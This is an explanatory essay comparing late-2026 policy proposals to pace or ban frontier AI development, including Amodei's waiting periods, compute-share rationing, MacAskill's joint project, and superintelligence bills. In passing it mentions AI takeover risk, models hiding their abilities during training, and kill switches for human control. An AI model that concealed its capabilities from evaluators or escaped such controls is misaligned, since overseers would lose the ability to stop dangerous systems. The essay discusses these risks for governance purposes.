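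Amodei's September plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators employee-level access, companies in democratic countries would agree on standards and limits, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned this plan into an outline for an American law. He still rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he thinks careful developers can make AI safe.

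According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the law would apply only to frontier companies and would have five parts:

- Companies would assess the risks every time they began to train a frontier model or use one internally, not only before release.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would check models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks. Regulators could block training and internal use as well as releases.
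- Every frontier company would have to accept embedded evaluators, much as banks accept supervisors.
- A company would have to wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. It could use the model for safety work during the wait, and an agency could extend the period.
- Regulators would block models that crossed capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

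At today's pace, with months between major models, the waiting period might not slow research much. A company could still use its previous model for research during the wait, so it would lose only the extra help that the new model could give. The wait would matter more if AI became able to build its own successor in days. However fast the AI worked, a 90-day wait would allow only about four successors a year, and a 60-day wait about six.

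Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, which would allow 26 rounds a year. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait may get longer over time. The company also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026) adds that it has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and that more than 100 others will follow. He also reports that Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

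The rule would apply only to a model that was "significantly" or "much" more capable than the last, so a company could try to avoid it by improving its models in many small steps. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI says in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) that the proposed waits are too short and that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

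Amodei prefers capability thresholds to caps on computing power, but he proposes no figures. An earlier Anthropic framework used compute thresholds to decide which developers the rules should cover. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* explains that the company wanted to eventually replace the compute thresholds with capability thresholds, because dangerous models will probably need less computing power over time. MIRI's drafters respond to the same trend with a very low compute cap and limits on research.

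A regulator can't test a model before somebody trains it, but evaluators could test saved copies during training and stop the run if the model became too capable. This would work if the model's abilities rose gradually and it didn't hide them. Amodei's plan therefore depends on people learning lessons in time, both during training and between generations of models.

### Whether regulators would brake in time

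In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) doubts that one popular version of pacing would stop development in time. Under this version, a company has to stop development if it can't convince outside auditors that a model is safe. Westover compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is may find that the brakes work more slowly than expected.

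Westover also argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgement while under heavy pressure to let companies continue, so companies might carry on much as before, but with official approval. This is a strong objection to relying on safety cases alone, but a weaker one to the waiting period, which applies whether or not anyone can show that a model is dangerous.

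Amodei has promised that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it could build AI safely. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Amodei doesn't explain how the company would find out that it couldn't. Mowshowitz also complains that companies aren't giving embedded evaluators full employee-like access because they want to protect their trade secrets.

Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI likes much of the November essay but doubts that Anthropic will fight for it. In a post quoted by Common Dreams, he wrote that the only federal bill the company's lobbyists had promoted did none of what Amodei describes. The company's lobbying doesn't make the plan worse as policy, but governments shouldn't count on companies to write the law or follow it voluntarily.

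### Rationing compute by use

The AI Futures Project thinks developers may get several critical tries, but it is much more pessimistic than Amodei about their chances. Its *How to pace the US frontier* describes four ways the American government could slow US companies, starting with the easiest.

One proposal is a temporary pause. A simple way to enforce it would be to make companies use all their computing power to run models for customers, which would leave none for training. A second proposal would reserve, say, 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable.

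Companies would have an incentive to relabel capabilities research as safety research. To discourage this, the proposal would require them to publish the code and results from the safety share, with a few exceptions. A company that used the share to improve its models would then be funding work that benefits its competitors. But companies might keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less relevant to frontier models.

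A rule that limits the share of a company's computing used for new models doesn't limit its total computing, so the amount used for new models can still grow. Suppose a company now uses half its computing to make models more capable, and the rule cuts that to 5%. If its stock of chips grows 2.5-fold a year, that 5% will equal the old amount after log 10 / log 2.5 ≈ 2.5 years. The rule would delay development substantially, but it wouldn't hold development at a fixed level as MIRI's cap tries to do.

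The third option would let companies use an AI model in their research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. This is a longer version of Amodei's wait, and its effect would also grow as AI became better at research. It would give the public and outside researchers more time with a model before it helped build its successor.

The fourth would cap each company's risk, as estimated by independent assessors. The group gives 1% a month as an example, assuming three frontier companies. Over 17 months, the chance of at least one disaster would be 1 − 0.99^51, or about 40%. That would still be a large improvement on the 75% risk that assessors assign to going at full speed in the group's purely illustrative example. The group also points out that American aviation rules allow only a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight-hour. A limit of 1% a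 month is about 14,000 times looser.

Someone who firmly holds the first-try premise would find this limit absurd, and many others might too. The group argues that staying much safer would probably mean falling behind China. The group would lower the limit if China adopted similar rules, so international agreement is more urgent than its domestic plan may suggest.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that the United States would lose less of its lead by slowing down than many people think. Chinese developers are about six or seven months behind, but would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If the frontier advanced more slowly, they would have less to copy. This strengthens the case for an American slowdown without a treaty, but it does little to support a long halt, because Chinese developers could still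 catch up with existing American models and then keep going, though probably more slowly.

### MacAskill's joint project

The philosopher William MacAskill would slow development by reducing the number of competitors. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), he suggests that a group of mostly democratic countries build advanced AI together. He presents the proposal as tentative and expects many of its details to be wrong.

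The proposed organisation would be modelled on Intelsat, which governments set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. The new organisation's founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and countries essential for making chips, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Taiwan wouldn't be a founder, which MacAskill hopes would make China more willing to join later.

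Members would ban frontier training outside the project. The project would hire one or more AI companies and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. This could bring AGI sooner, which MacAskill would accept in exchange for more control. For example, the project could stop for a few months at dangerous points because it would have no close competitor to overtake it.

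The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to win most decisions alone. Releasing a model's weights or changing the values that developers train into it would need two thirds of the votes and the support of two thirds of the founders. With nine founders, the United States would need at least five others to agree. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches. If technically possible, members would also divide the encrypted weights among themselves, so that no government could seize the AI.

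MacAskill is at least as worried about one country using AI to dominate the rest as he is about alignment failing, so the plan has elaborate voting rules but no fixed cap on training. Non-members that stopped frontier training would get a share of the project's profits and access to its AI, while those that continued would lose AI-related trade.

The plan also depends on learning along the way. The project would keep building more capable systems until it reached superintelligence, pausing when the evidence warranted it. But a government in the project might resist a pause if it thought China was catching up, particularly since the founders would have paid for enormous training runs.

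MIRI's drafters also imagine a globally monitored project at the end of their halt, but only after years of successful alignment research. MacAskill wants one soon, so that the project itself can choose when to slow down. Someone who accepted the first-try premise might prefer MacAskill's plan to an open race, but would still object to attempting superintelligence before anyone knew how to align it.

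### Bans on superintelligence

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatures. The signatories ranged from Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon. The organisers mentioned the loss of jobs, freedom and human control as well as extinction.

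The first condition resembles MIRI's demand for an established consensus. The second would keep even a safe superintelligence illegal if the public didn't want one. Someone can therefore sign the statement without believing that alignment must work on the first try. But the statement contains no compute limit and doesn't explain how a government would recognise a forbidden project before it succeeded.

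ControlAI, a non-profit that Miotti now runs, has tried to answer that question in British law. Its *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as an AI that could seriously damage national security because it can overpower or get around the government, armed forces, intelligence services and police. Anyone who developed one deliberately or recklessly could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater.

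The bill also covers "precursor skills", which include hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technologies. Developers would have to take precautions against improving these skills in their AIs, for instance by filtering training data. It would also be a crime to substantially automate AI research unless a person had approved the AI's aims and methods before each important stage.

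The bill's compute provisions would require monitoring but would not cap compute. Designated suppliers would have to keep a register of who used their chips, how much they used and for what purpose. They would also have to report their total capacity to ministers, and report any crime they suspected.

In practice, the bill could restrict frontier training more than this suggests. If a developer's work materially improved a precursor skill, a court would presume the work carried a substantial risk of leading to superintelligence. Better general models are usually better at hacking, so many frontier projects would meet that test. Prosecutors would then have to show that the developer disregarded the risk in a way a reasonable person wouldn't have. A small training run might be illegal if it produced a model that was excellent at hacking, even though a very large run might still be legal.

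The Labour MP Alex Sobel presented the bill in September 2026. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills from individual MPs very rarely become law. Sobel hoped the bill would push the government to treat superintelligence as a national security issue and put it on the G20 agenda when Britain chairs the group in 2027. More than 125 parliamentarians support ControlAI's call for binding rules. Sobel had earlier proposed a narrower measure, described in ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, that would let ministers shut down data centres in an emergency. This power would be useful to people who expect to correct mistakes, provided they can still stop the emergency.

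Des Browne (2026), a former British defence secretary, argues that no state has an interest in anyone building an uncontrollable technology that would strip every state of its sovereignty. This argument could appeal to governments that aren't sure superintelligence would cause extinction. It is less persuasive to a leader who expects to control the AI, since that leader might see the technology as a way to gain power over everyone else.

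U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulations were in place. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that it would also direct the government to work with other countries to prevent superintelligence worldwide. Sanders objected to leaving the decision to a few technology companies, and cited the Hugging Face attack as evidence that the companies were losing control.

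The campaign group PauseAI is much more specific about hardware. *Building the Pause Button* (2025) proposes FLOP limits that manufacturers would build into chips, along with licences, caps on chip production, and systems for tracking chips and their users. These controls are the closest to MIRI's. Aguirre's cap and the hardwired pause also limit computing directly, but most of the other proposals don't.

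| Proposal | What it would prohibit | Compute rule |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 statement | superintelligence, until both conditions hold | none |
| ControlAI's bill, which Sobel presented | superintelligence and largely automated AI research | registers of users, no maximum |
| Sanders and Casar | superintelligence permanently, advanced development temporarily | none announced |
| PauseAI | training runs that are too large | FLOP limits in chips, production caps |
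| Amodei | training and releases that regulators consider too dangerous | none |
| AI Futures Project | depends on the option | minimum shares for customers and safety |
| MacAskill | frontier training outside the joint project | no figure |

Under a ban without a compute rule, judges and regulators would have to decide which projects were heading towards superintelligence. That is a serious weakness for anyone who thinks a single mistake could be final. For others, such a ban has the advantage of leaving large but harmless projects alone.

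### Miotti's objection to pacing

Miotti objects that pacing does not remove the threat. If a superintelligence would kill everyone, reaching it a year or two later is only a small improvement. Sanders and Casar make much the same point when they call for a ban in response to Amodei's plan.

The reply is that the size of the threat can change. Amodei rejects the comparison of building AI to rolling dice, because the risk depends on how developers train, test and control their systems. On this view, slowing down reduces the threat if researchers use the time well. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, similarly treats restraint as one of three factors in developing AI safely, along with progress in safety research and the ability to evaluate risks. A slowdown that didn't improve the other two would mostly postpone the danger.

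Miotti's objection also applies to some bans. MIRI's drafters and the October statement would both allow superintelligence eventually, so they too are proposing a delay. When nobody knows whether the next step is safe, a conditional ban keeps development illegal until supporters of development have made their case, while most versions of pacing let it continue unless a regulator finds a reason to stop it or the rules require a wait. Governments should prefer the ban if the first serious failure would be final, but pacing sacrifices less and may be enough if they will probably get several smaller warnings.

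Christiano's warning that AI could take over within three years makes this harder for supporters of pacing. They may be right that researchers can learn what they need, but a 90-day wait would give researchers little time. Someone could therefore reject the first-try premise and still think Amodei's numbers should be several times larger.

### What governments would support in late 2026

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals in Congress, none of which has become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and all would let states keep stronger rules. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

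The third, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, is the closest to Amodei's plan. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. But most of it wouldn't start for 18 months. If the largest training runs kept growing fivefold a year, they would be about 11 times bigger by then.

President Trump's position has shifted but is not much clearer. In early November 2026, Reuters reported that Trump had said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's bad elements needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". His administration has been more open to voluntary measures. Amodei notes that a White House accord on superintelligence encourages outside evaluation across the industry.

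The British government won't support Sobel's bill, but it is exploring narrower measures against risks to national security, according to Figueiredo (2026) in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*.

Talks between the United States and China have produced only modest steps. In September, around the time of a Chinese state visit, the White House announced measures towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A hotline suits people who expect warnings, because it would help the two governments respond to an accident and keep it from turning into a conflict. It wouldn't limit training or allow inspections.

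China's government has said since its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative that AI should remain under human control. It also opposes using technological monopolies and coercive measures to stop other countries from developing AI. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) reports Chinese concern that the American calls for a slowdown are a coordinated attempt to stop China from catching up. Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the state-run Global Times describing the September plan as a way "to curb China's AI development".

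The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking machines out of China while both sides slow down. A larger American lead would leave more room to be careful, but his plan asks China to accept a permanent disadvantage, which Salib thinks it won't do. Chinese leaders might find an equal limit on both countries easier to accept, though nothing in their public statements suggests that they would sign a halt.

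### Controls that both sides would accept

Supporters of pacing and supporters of a halt agree on more than their arguments suggest. They could work together on at least three things now:

- **Chip tracking.** Amodei supports the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. MIRI needs the same information to find clusters.
- **Research on verification.** The July letter's signatories want tools that would let countries slow down together. Inspectors would need many of the same tools to enforce a halt.
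- **Outside evaluation.** Embedded evaluators could report dangerous models to a regulator under a pacing law, or check for forbidden training under a treaty.

They would disagree about how to use some of these controls. Amodei wants to track chips partly to keep them out of China, while MIRI's treaty would normally let member states trade them and would give Chinese officials access to American data centres. A tracking system that only American officials could read would help enforce export controls but do little to reassure China. If governments want to keep the option of a treaty, they should design the system so that both countries can check it.

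MIRI's other demands have much less support among people who expect to correct mistakes as they go. Few of them want governments to ban training above 10^24 FLOP now, move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into a monitored site, or restrict ordinary AI research. They also don't generally want a halt that could last for decades, or airstrikes on countries that refuse to join. Some might support a tighter cap or a long halt after an incident worse than the one at Hugging Face, but MIRI wants those measures in place before any such incident.
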